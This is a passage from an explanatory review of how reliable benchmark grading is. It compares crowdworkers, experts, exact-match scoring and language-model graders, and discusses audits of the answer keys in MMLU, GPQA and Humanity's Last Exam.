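These figures probably overstate both groups' accuracy, because nobody checked the pages on which they agreed. The researchers who reviewed the disputed pages had also promoted crowd judging in earlier work, and they knew no more about the search requests than the crowdworkers did. For a request about folk remedies for a sore throat, the NIST assessor rejected pages about "home" or "herbal" remedies, and the researchers sided with the crowd on eight of the nine disputed pages they examined. Most people would probably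 agree with the researchers, but the assessor may have interpreted the request more narrowly.

The crowd's judgments were good enough for comparing search systems. The ranking based on them had a Kendall correlation of 0.947 with the ranking based on NIST's judgments of the same pages. When Kutlu and colleagues randomly changed NIST's judgments on 20 percent of the pages, the correlation averaged 0.882. Crowdworkers therefore tended to disagree with NIST on pages that had little effect on the ranking.

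The most obvious argument for crowd graders is that they cost less. Five crowd judgments of a page cost 25 cents in pay, whereas Xu and colleagues paid experts $3.25 to judge each pair of long answers, which took 15 to 30 minutes. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, and pay is only part of the cost. Nahum and colleagues paid $572 for 1,200 usable crowd labels, about 48 cents each, but also had to review and reject 1,163 other submissions.

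Crowdworkers are also closer to a system's ordinary users, so their opinions are direct evidence of whether readers find an answer clear. In the explanations Xu and colleagues studied, ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both experts and crowdworkers. The same argument doesn't apply to factual accuracy, because an answer that persuades most readers can still be wrong.

The case for crowd graders is weakest in specialized subjects. Kutlu and colleagues judged that 16 of the disputed pages required expert knowledge of subjects such as the American Revolution. They attributed 45 percent of the individual crowd judgments on those pages to human error, compared with 12.5 percent of the NIST judgments. They also cite earlier research which found that non-experts made large enough errors on specialized searches to distort the evaluation of search systems.

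### Which mistakes a vote can remove

Adding crowdworkers helps when their mistakes are independent. Abad and Moschitti (2016), in *Taking the best from the Crowd*, had five workers judge whether newspaper passages answered 527 questions from the TREC contests of 2002 and 2003, with 20 passages per question. The workers were unanimous on 51.8 percent of the passages, and an expert reviewed the rest.

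If all five were equally accurate, made independent mistakes and found every passage equally hard, this level of unanimity would mean each was right 87.7 percent of the time. All five would then be wrong together on fewer than one of the 10,540 passages. Under those assumptions, it makes sense to spend the expert's time only on the disputed passages.

But the expert never saw the mistakes that all five workers shared, so the expert's labels can't be used to estimate how often these occurred. For example, one question asked where Hans Christian Andersen was born, and the answer key was "Denmark". A passage about his fairy tales being published in Denmark contains the right word but doesn't answer the question. Five workers skimming for "Denmark" could all accept it, and the error would enter the final data.

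In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the workers seem to have shared a tendency to answer "consistent". The published figures imply that they gave this answer 69 percent of the time, although only about 37 percent of the texts were originally labeled consistent. A worker has to find a contradiction to call a text inconsistent, so someone in a hurry is likely to answer "consistent".

Their votes are close to what people would produce without reading the texts at all:

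| | Workers answering "consistent" at random 69% of the time | Actual workers |
|---|---|---|
| All three answer "consistent" | 33% | 36% |
| Majority answers "consistent" | 77% | 76% |

With five such workers, the majority would answer "consistent" about 83 percent of the time, which is even further from the correct share. Adding votes reinforces any error the workers share, whether it comes from a habit or a misconception. The same problem would arise with graders who accept any answer that sounds plausible.

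Stricter recruitment can raise agreement without fixing this, as with the summary raters Zhang and colleagues selected. Nahum and colleagues found a similar pattern in SummEval, a set of summaries rated by experts and by crowdworkers with at least 10,000 approved tasks. Two crowdworkers gave the same rating 65.6 percent of the time and two experts 60.4 percent, but the crowd's ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. The experts were again the standard, so the crowd may have been consistently rating something else rather than making mistakes. Either way, hiring more of the same workers would not have brought the two groups closer.

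*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes conversations in which crowdworkers' readings of a reply ranged from dismissive to validating, while no two experts disagreed that widely. Averaging these crowd ratings gives a neutral score that may not match anyone's reading of the reply.

The supporting sentences that Kutlu and colleagues collected allowed them to sort the crowd's errors by cause. The percentages are shares of the individual crowd errors on the 200 disputed pages:

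| Cause | Share of errors | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked relevant content | 41% | More workers, if they overlook different things |
| Misunderstood the request | 40% | Clearer instructions |
| Did not attempt the task honestly | 16% | Automatic checks, more workers |
| Chose a verdict that contradicted their own evidence | 3% | A clearer rating scale, more workers |

Changing the task can improve crowd grades more than adding votes. When Kutlu and colleagues let workers finish one search request before starting another, agreement between the workers' majority vote and NIST rose from 67.3 to 78.1 percent on a test of 370 pages. Workers who switched between requests had tended to rate pages too generously.

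Voting does not always filter out dishonest work either. On the sore-throat request, 184 of the 500 judgments were spam. If these were spread at random, spammers would have been the majority on about a quarter of the pages. Many spammers had copied their supporting sentences from other pages, which software can easily detect.

Factual mistakes that most workers share are harder to remove. Giving workers reliable sources may help, but they also have to realize that a claim needs checking.

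Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found that even fairly qualified annotators overlooked many apparent medical errors. In the first pass, medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers checked chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections section by section. In 1,741 sections, at least two annotators agreed there was a factual claim to check. They were unanimous about accuracy in 1,339 of these and unanimously found an error in only six.

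Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then reviewed 834 suspicious sections. In 70.3 percent of the comparisons between a first-pass annotator and a medical expert, the expert found an error where the annotator had found none. The reverse happened in 2.6 percent. Comparisons with the fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence, gave similar figures of 63.6 and 4.8 percent.

The 70 percent figure comes from a sample full of likely misses, so it does not estimate the share of all errors that the annotators missed. Nearly half of the reviewed sections were included because GPT-5 had flagged an error that no annotator had reported. The reviewers also read comments describing the suspected errors, which may have made them more likely to agree. The study is still good evidence that unanimous approval of a long answer is a weak sign of accuracy, because the annotators could all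 miss the same error.

### Where experts disagree

Expert reviewers also disagree with each other. In Cecil and Freedman's study, two medical experts reviewing the same section agreed 81 percent of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67 percent. Corrected for chance, the medical experts' agreement was only 0.05, mainly because they found errors in almost every section. With so few error-free sections, the study can't show whether they could reliably tell sound medical claims from faulty ones.

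Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, looked more closely at how physicians judge answers. They hired six physicians with 3 to 15 years of experience in patient care to rate answers to 100 real patient questions. Each question had one answer by a doctor, one by GPT-4 and one by Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time. The researchers left disagreements unresolved because they wanted to measure them.

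The figures below are Randolph's kappa, a version that assumes random graders would use every category equally often. The ranges reflect two ways of handling the sentence ratings:

| What the physicians rated | Whole answers | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Mention of risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

A physician can usually check a medical claim from a single sentence, so judging sentences separately improved agreement on correctness. But relevance depends on the whole answer. To rate an answer's mention of risks, physicians had to decide which warnings it should have included, and they often disagreed.

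Scores also depended on whether physicians rated whole answers or single sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the doctor-written answers scored 0.78 for correctness when rated whole and 0.99 when rated by sentence. GPT-4's answers rose only from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93. The doctors' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers confused length with quality. That is plausible, but rating sentences separately also makes it difficult to penalize an answer for what it leaves out. Without an independent standard, the study can't show which score is more accurate.

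In either case, experts can deduct a large part of the score from answers that other experts wrote carefully. Experts also disagree about short answers. The four experts who wrote the guidelines for Natural Questions considered about a third of the sampled short answers debatable.

School and university tests provide much more data on what makes experts disagree. In *Determinants of grader agreement*, Padó and Padó (2021) analyzed six collections of short student answers, each graded by two people. The graders were teachers, researchers, research assistants or a testing company's trained staff. Padó and Padó counted two grades as agreeing if they differed by less than half the available points. By this lenient standard, agreement ranged from 77 percent for a university programming course to 96 percent for questions from the US immigration quiz.

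In a statistical model that separated the effects of the answer, the question and the collection, graders disagreed more about longer answers. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of agreement fell by about 36 percent in tests of subject knowledge and about 32 percent in language tests.

Graders agreed more often on correct answers than on incorrect ones. For subject questions that only required recall, the odds of agreement were about 3.1 times as high. Padó and Padó suggest that this is because graders can match a correct answer to the reference, whereas students can be wrong in many ways. On questions that required understanding, the ratio fell to about 1.3, since students can also express a sound explanation in many ways. These ratios are approximate because the researchers relied on the recorded grades to decide which answers were correct.

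On benchmarks with short factual answers, disagreement measured on a weak system's responses tends to overstate how often graders would disagree about a system that is always right. The overstatement is much smaller for questions that call for an explanation.

Some of the disputes had little to do with knowledge. One question asked for a reason the original colonists came to America. A student answered "gold", and graders had to decide whether that was close enough to "economic opportunity", one of the reference answers. Another question asked for three requirements from a German job advertisement. A student correctly named two, and one grader accepted the answer while the other rejected it, since the grading scale did not allow partial credit. A grading rule written in advance would settle both cases.

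## String matching and language-model graders checked against people

Exact match grades every system's answers by the same fixed rule, but it works well only if the answer key lists every acceptable wording. If a system answers every question correctly but uses a listed wording only 70 percent of the time, it scores 70 percent. An equally correct system that answers in full sentences might score 20 percent. The highest score a system can get under exact match therefore depends on its phrasing as well as on the benchmark.

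### What people found among the rejected answers

In 2020, the organizers of EfficientQA, a contest for question-answering systems, had people re-judge the systems' answers. The questions came from Natural Questions, and each had up to five listed answers. Three raters labeled each system's answer definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect, searching the web when necessary.

The top entry scored 54.0 percent by exact match, but the raters found 65.8 percent of its answers definitely correct. The runner-up rose from 53.9 to 67.4 percent and took the lead. Also counting possibly correct answers would add about 12 points to each score.

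The organizers then examined 50 questions where the raters had accepted an unlisted answer as definitely correct. In 60 percent of these, the answer meant the same as a listed one, as with "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE". Other accepted answers differed from the listed ones in how much detail they gave, or were answers to ambiguous questions. For "who has the most Super Bowl rings", two of three raters marked Tom Brady definitely correct, although two coaches had more. The raters split three ways on the Pittsburgh Steelers, which is the right answer if "who" means a team.

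Exact match did even more damage to the scores of language models that answer in sentences. Kamalloo and colleagues tested 12 systems on 301 questions from NQ-Open. As described earlier, two of the authors judged the answers and a third person settled their disagreements. The judges did not know which system had produced an answer or whether it came from the key. The team added every accepted answer to the key and rescored all 12 systems. These are five of them:

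| System | Exact match | Human judgment | Share of correct answers that exact match accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 18% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 45% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 73% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 74% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 78% |

The last column shows the sensitivity of exact match for each system, which is also the highest exact-match score a fully correct system could get if it phrased its answers the same way. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, tended to write sentences such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the answer key had "1995". Showing it 64 sample questions and answers raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its accuracy as judged by people by only 4, so most of the apparent improvement was in format.

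The version with examples moved from eleventh place to first. Across all 12 systems, the Kendall correlation between the exact-match ranking and the human one was only 0.23. Human judgment could only raise scores in this study, because a system that had matched an originally listed answer kept its point even if that answer was wrong.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, made a larger comparison, called EVOUNA, with five systems, 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. For the language models they used a looser string test, which accepts a response if a listed answer appears anywhere in it. This test still gave GPT-4 only 61.8 percent on Natural Questions, compared with 78.8 percent from a human judge. They also tried GPT-3.5 as a grader. The table shows how often each method gave the same verdict as the human judge on Natural Questions:

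| Answers from | String matching | GPT-3.5 as grader | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 89.7% | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8% | 84.1% | 96.8% |
| ChatGPT | 80.3% | 82.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 80.9% | 96.6% |
| Bing Chat | 82.3% | 69.5% | 95.5% |

The model grader beat string matching on the short answers of DPR + FiD, a system that retrieves passages and generates an answer from them. The grader did much worse on Bing Chat's long answers.

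Unlike Kamalloo and colleagues, Wang and colleagues had their judges follow the answer key even where it contained factual errors. One question asks where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, and the key is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". The judges rejected "the East Side of town", which is also true. The human scores in EVOUNA therefore measure whether answers match the key in meaning, and may still understate how many were right.

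### How a model grader reaches its verdict

A model grader is given the question, the listed answer and the system's answer, along with instructions that determine how much it should rely on the listed answer. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tells the grader to accept only answers that mean the same as the listed one and adds, "Do not rely on external knowledge." The prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) includes worked examples, one of which asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. The answer "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" contains both listed names, so a loose string test would accept it even though Susan is invented.

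Early model graders often missed invented details of this kind. Kamalloo and colleagues had InstructGPT grade its own answers. People had rejected 86 of these answers, 47 of which contained claims that no source supported. Of those 47, InstructGPT accepted 30 and GPT-4, then new, accepted nine.

InstructGPT's total was closer to the human figure than this suggests, at 77.1 percent compared with 71.4, a difference of only 17 answers. If the grader accepted at least 30 wrong answers, it must also have rejected at least 13 correct ones.

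The GPT-3.5 grader in EVOUNA was the same model, text-davinci-003, but it erred in the opposite direction. The published figures imply that it accepted about 94 percent of the correct answers from DPR + FiD and only about 65 percent of those from Bing Chat. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since Kamalloo and colleagues asked whether the answer was correct, while Wang and colleagues asked whether it was correct according to the listed answers. But the answers also came from different systems, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the prompt.

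Telling a grader to follow the answer key keeps the grader's own factual mistakes out of the score, but mistakes in the key still affect it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines an ideal grader as one that follows the listed answer. By that standard, a grader fails if it recognizes that the key is wrong and accepts the true answer. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders without a listed answer tend to accept too many wrong responses, while graders that rely only on the listed answer inherit the key's gaps.

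### Rulings from quiz competitions

Quiz competitions have had to settle disputed answers for decades, because contestants complain about inconsistent rulings. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, adapted the rules of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show, and National Academic Quiz Tournaments, a company that runs quiz competitions. Their version has seven rules for grading computer systems. These are some of their examples:

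| Question | Listed answer | System's answer | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What year did World War II end? | Sep 2, 1945 | 1945 | Correct, because the question asks for a year |
| How tall can a giraffe grow? | 16–20 feet | 18 feet | Incorrect, because the answer must be a range |
| When did the Golden State Warriors win the NBA championship? | 2015, 2017 | 2022 | Correct, although the key omits it |

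The giraffe ruling is debatable, but graders can apply it consistently if the rule is written down. The basketball ruling requires knowledge that is not in the answer key, so a program that only compares the two answers cannot make it reliably.

Li and colleagues used disputed *Jeopardy!* rulings as a hard test because such rulings take years of experience to get right. Their grader is a small program trained on examples that GPT-4 generated from the rules. It agreed with the experts more often than did exact match, word overlap or BEM, an older model trained to recognize equivalent answers.

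They also found that a grader can fail badly on an unfamiliar kind of question. BEM, which was trained on SQuAD answers, disagreed with people on 702 of 1,688 answers from ROPES, a test of reasoning about causes and effects. It treated related words such as "Wednesday" and "Thursday" or "more" and "less" as equivalent. Exact match wrongly rejected only 102 of the answers. Word overlap misjudged 51 when an answer needed an F1 of 0.5 to pass, but 303 when it needed 0.3.

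### Recent graders and the answers they find difficult

By 2026 model graders were very reliable on answers that leave little to interpret. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers to exam questions whose correct answers are whole numbers, and it agreed with a rule-based program in 99.3 percent of 70,431 cases. The comparison left out about a quarter of the responses because the program could not find a final answer in them, and those were probably harder to grade.

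Graders have more room to disagree when the answer is a list. For *ListQA* (2026), people checked 3,313 items in models' lists and agreed with the language-model grader on 92.8 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.793. The model was slightly stricter than the people.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, two of the authors checked a model's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers against official answers and the relevant legal documents:

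| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Model grader rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader's agreement rate is 88.3 percent, but it is much more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one. Its specificity is 96.8 percent (27.1 / 28.0), while its sensitivity is only 85 percent (61.2 / 72.0). A system that always answered correctly in GPT-4o's style would therefore score about 85 percent. Many of the rejected answers were consistent with the official one but less specific.

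Graders can also be too lenient. *BLUEX v2* (2026) had two people apply a marking scheme to open-ended answers from Brazilian university entrance exams. The two agreed on 94.5 percent of 200 criteria, and the model grader agreed with one of them on 89.5 percent and the other on 87.0 percent. Its most common mistake was to give credit where people gave none. Accepting wrong answers shrinks the differences between systems as much as rejecting the same share of correct ones, although *BLUEX v2* describes leniency as the better kind of mistake for ranking models.

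*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) found much weaker agreement between GPT-5.4 and human graders on a chatbot's answers to students' questions about policies. GPT-5.4 gave the answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, compared with 1.24 from people, and the kappa was 0.144. GPT-5.4 judged the answers against the passages the chatbot had retrieved. If those passages were incomplete or irrelevant, an answer could match them and still be wrong.

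Long arguments are also difficult to grade. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that when models graded people's mathematical solutions, their grades differed from human graders' much more than human graders' differed from one another. In 20 of 64 examined cases, the model graded a logical gap too leniently.

Agreement between model graders and people can also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the answer. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal problems, the correlation between model and human scores for reaching the right result was 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on solutions written by models. A grader that does well on human exam papers may therefore be less reliable on a benchmark for language models.

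A grader's consistency is not good evidence of its accuracy. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen each score 996 students' science answers three times. The averaged scores were almost perfectly repeatable, with reliability of at least 0.977 out of 1. But when Zhao and Li set the pass mark at an average of 3 out of 4, the models' kappa with the official labels ranged from only 0.49 to 0.59. Qianwen failed half of the officially correct answers. Its average score for a correct answer was 2.92, just below the pass mark, so a different pass mark would have changed the result considerably.

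Adding questions does not remove a grader's preference for particular systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) expresses the limit as a formula. Let S be the variance in quality between systems, and let G be the variance that arises because graders favor different systems. With one grader and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the comparison approaches

S / (S + G)

If S is four times G, reliability cannot exceed 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability falls as the systems become more similar, because S shrinks. The formula applies to both people and models that score one answer at a time. In a matched comparison, models were more self-consistent than human experts and far more self-consistent than crowdworkers.

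### When the grader is weaker than the system

A grader that was good enough for older systems may misgrade the answers of newer ones. Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems, came with a model grader, Omni-Judge. In its developers' tests, Omni-Judge agreed with GPT-4o more than 90 percent of the time.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, tested Omni-Judge on stronger models. They cleaned up the benchmark to make Omni-MATH-2 and had five leading models answer 4,181 of its problems. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini then graded the same answers. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with GPT-5 mini as the grader but not with Omni-Judge. The choice of grader mattered most on the hardest problems. Omni-Judge scored one model 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest problems and 12 points lower on the hardest.

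The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two PhD-level mathematicians examined 100 of them. The problem or the answer key was flawed in 14 cases. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 percent of the others, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal.

One answer key gave the sum, for i from 1 to n, of the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1. GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. Both equal 4 when n = 3, and the mathematicians confirmed with the help of several models that they are equal for every n. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because the formulas looked different.

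If the sample is representative, Omni-Judge misjudged about 280 of GPT-5's answers, or nearly 7 percent. GPT-5's total score was still almost the same with either grader, because Omni-Judge wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected.

GPT-5 mini, the stronger grader, also made mistakes. One problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The answer key lists four pairs, but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every solution. Omni-Judge accepted it, but GPT-5 mini rejected it because its instructions were to treat the answer key as correct.

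The mathematicians reviewed only the cases where the two graders disagreed, so the study cannot show how often both graders made the same mistake. GPT-5 mini was also grading answers from GPT-5, a closely related model, and the two may make some of the same mistakes.

### Panels of graders

Using several graders can help even when they share many errors. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) used two language models to judge each answer and a third only when the first two disagreed. It compared the panel's verdicts with the majority verdict of three graduate students on answers from four systems to questions from four benchmarks. In all 16 combinations of system and benchmark, the panel agreed with the students more closely, as measured by kappa, than any single model did. Kappa ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for the panel and from 0.28 to 0.61 for string matching. But the third model can't correct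 an answer that the first two both misjudge, because it is used only when they disagree.

The evidence on larger panels is mixed. Kohli's panel of nine models, which was worth only about two independent votes, barely beat the best single model on the sentence task described earlier. On a similar task, the panel was right 77.7 percent of the time and the best model 84.2 percent, because weaker models could outvote the best one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 model-and-prompt combinations outperformed every member at labeling online products, even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

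Kohli's comparison puts panels at a disadvantage because it picks the best model after the results are known. That model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one task and Qwen3-32B on another. Without a sample of answers that people have checked, a benchmark maker can't know which model to choose, and a panel offers some protection against a bad choice.

Panels can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 comparisons judged by ten models. The result was statistically significant in 79 percent of the samples when they counted every vote as independent evidence, but in only 52 percent when they counted each comparison once.

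A common suggestion is to combine models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the benefit may be small. If two graders accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one grader accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent. The share of false claims accepted by both would be 0.5 percent if their errors were independent and about 2.5 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. It could not exceed 5 percent at any correlation, because the better grader accepts only that many.

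Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Using more accurate graders is likely to help more than using graders from different families.

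Some errors that models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both statements, they share at least one error. This check misses cases where both models accept only the false statement.

### Re-checking every system's rejected answers

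Researchers often read a few systems' rejected answers and find some that deserve credit. Giving credit only to those systems is unfair to the others. Suppose two equally good systems each give three correct answers that a 200-question key omits. If researchers check only one system, it gains 1.5 percentage points over the other.

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, ran into this problem with 200 Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to one word. For example, "a caregiver", "a member of a religious order" and "a family member" lead to *zuster*, which means both "sister" and "nurse". The key had overlooked *broeder*, the male equivalent.

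Van Noord and Voors found four acceptable answers missing from the key while analyzing the mistakes of three models and one person, then realized that nobody had checked the other participants' answers as carefully. Across all the experiments, 18,866 different answers had been marked wrong, too many to read, so they reviewed the 532 unchecked answers that occurred at least six times. Only three deserved credit. They added these and the earlier four to the key and rescored every experiment, which changed the scores only slightly.

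Adding an alternative answer to the shared key gives credit to every system that gave that answer, including systems whose answers nobody read. The threshold of six also suited the models, because each was given every puzzle with its clues in six different orders, so a model that gave the same answer every time would reach the threshold by itself.

The human participants lacked this protection because each answered a puzzle only once. Nobody fully analyzed the mistakes of eight of them, so an unusual but correct answer from one of those eight would have been missed unless models had also given it often. Systems tested later face a similar disadvantage, because they may give correct answers that no earlier participant gave.

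## What experts find when they re-check answer keys

The corrections described so far mostly came from people reading particular systems' answers. An expert audit instead starts from the questions and the answer key. Its result depends on how good the benchmark is, but also on which questions the auditors choose, how long they spend on each one and how many must object before a question counts as faulty.

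### MMLU-Redux: 100 questions from each subject

Students collected MMLU's questions from freely available online sources such as textbooks, exam papers and quizzes. To find out how many were faulty, Gema and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects. Fourteen experts created MMLU-Redux by re-annotating all 5,700 questions, an average of about 400 each, and consulting the original source when they could find it.

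The annotators first decided whether the question was clear, and then whether the options were. If both were, they worked out which options were correct and compared them with the key. This gave five types of error:

| Error type | Typical cause | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | It refers to an earlier question that is missing | Flawed question |
| Unclear options | One option was split into two during copying | Flawed question |
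| No correct option | The right option was lost when five were cut to four | Flawed question |
| Several correct options | One option is a synonym of the listed answer | Incomplete key |
| Wrong listed answer | Someone recorded the wrong option | Key error |

Gema and colleagues found errors in more than 9 percent of the questions they sampled, but they estimate the rate for all of MMLU at 6.49 percent. The rates differ because the sample gives every subject equal weight, while MMLU has many more questions on some subjects than on others. Suppose a benchmark has 1,500 law questions and 150 virology questions, and 4 percent of the law questions and half of the virology questions are faulty. A sample of 100 from each subject would have an error rate of 27 percent, but the rate for the whole benchmark would be only 8.2 percent.

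Virology had by far the most errors of any subject in MMLU, with 57 of the 100 sampled questions affected. About a third of the sample had a wrong listed answer, and about 15 percent had unclear questions. One item included sending the American army to West Africa as a way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Many of the wrong answers were to simple questions, such as how to describe a pandemic, so Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when the questions were extracted from a virology textbook.

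Error rates were above 20 percent in logical fallacies and college chemistry, and above 10 percent in eight other subjects. Some college chemistry questions had run over several lines in the original source, and in the benchmark part of the question had become option A and the real option D was missing. In one formal logic item, the answer key marked "(F and L) and not C" as correct but the equivalent "F and L and not C" as incorrect.

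Some faults were harder to spot because the question looked complete. The law questions assume US law without mentioning it. In the "global facts" subject, one question is about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, and two reputable sources give conflicting answers.

Three annotators independently checked five of the error-prone subjects. Their agreement on whether a question had an error, measured by kappa, was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. If two annotators each find errors in 57 percent of questions, a kappa of 0.67 means they disagree on about one question in six. Different annotators could therefore have found a virology error rate several points higher or lower, but it would still have been very high.

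### GPQA: how much a wrong answer from an expert reveals

GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To check each question, GPQA's makers had another expert in the same field answer it. The question's writer could then revise it before a second expert tried it. Three people from outside the field also attempted each question.

Experts gave the listed answer 65 percent of the time on GPQA's full set of questions, before any filtering. In a post on an NYU website, one of GPQA's makers concludes that up to 35 percent of the questions may contain mistakes. The true share is probably lower, because an expert can also get a sound question wrong.

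To see how much this matters, let f be the share of faulty questions, s the share of sound questions that experts get wrong, and c the share of faulty questions on which they still choose the listed answer. Then:

expert accuracy = (1 − f) × (1 − s) + f × c

so f = (1 − s − expert accuracy) / (1 − s − c)

An accuracy of 65 percent fits very different error rates:

| Sound questions that experts get wrong | Faulty questions, if experts never match a faulty key | Faulty questions, if experts match it a quarter of the time |
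|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.0% | 46.7% |
| 10% | 27.8% | 38.5% |
| 20% | 18.8% | 27.3% |
| 30% | 7.1% | 11.1% |

The last column shows that 35 percent is not a strict maximum. Someone who guesses among four options will match a faulty key a quarter of the time, which hides some of the faults. But experts probably get more than 10 percent of such difficult questions wrong, so 35 percent is still a reasonable upper estimate.

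GPQA tries to separate the experts' mistakes from the question writers' by reviewing all the experts' comments. In a quarter of the cases where experts disagreed with the key, they admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting these cases as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65 to 74 percent. The other 26 percent remain in doubt, since they include any mistakes the experts did not notice.

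Experts may also blame themselves when the question is partly at fault. One physics question asked about the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, although these operators describe processes that act on states. The first expert to check it wrote, "I made a careless mistake, indeed", and liked the question. The second pointed out the faulty wording, but only after the single round of revision had ended. The listed answer could still be found by elimination, so a correct system would not necessarily lose a point.

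Most researchers use a smaller part of GPQA called the diamond set. It includes a question only if both experts gave the listed answer, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. The NYU post estimates that between 74 and 100 percent of the questions in this set are sound, and its author guesses the share is near the top of that range.

A rough calculation supports the guess. Suppose 26 percent of the full set is faulty, and experts match the key on 80 percent of the sound questions and 25 percent of the faulty ones. These rates fit the observed overall match rate of 65 percent. If the two experts answer independently, 3.3 percent of the questions on which both match the key are faulty. If the second expert always repeats the first one's choice on faulty questions, perhaps because they share a misconception, the share rises to 12.1 percent.

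More checking would have been expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000, and experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. The post's rough breakdown allows 30 minutes for writing a question and 15 minutes for each expert check. People from outside the field, who could earn large bonuses for correct answers, spent more than 35 minutes per question on average.

### How Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions

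The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) by inviting specialists around the world to submit questions that leading models could not answer correctly. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The top 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Contributors of accepted questions could also become co-authors of the paper.

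Contributors had to supply an answer and a detailed explanation. Several models tried each question, which went to human reviewers only if the models failed or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. This kind of filter also favors questions with wrong keys, as explained earlier. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer.

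Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then checked the submissions. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help contributors improve it. In the second, organizers and reviewers approved the best questions. About 6,000 candidates remained before the final selection, which produced a public set of 2,500 questions and a separate private set.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not require reviewers to fully verify an answer's explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes. A reviewer could approve an answer because its explanation looked plausible, whereas GPQA's experts had to solve each question themselves. After HLE's release, the organizers invited the public to report errors.

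### Why two audits of HLE disagree

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published a review of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research directly contradicted 29 percent of the answers. The review combined human judgment with AI-backed analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

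One disputed question asks how soon a single-dose glass ampule must be used after it is opened in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded from the US pharmacy standard that the one-hour limit applies only to vials and that an ampule must be used immediately. FutureHouse also found a set of slides that could mislead a reader into answering one hour, so a system that relied on those slides would get credit for the mistake.

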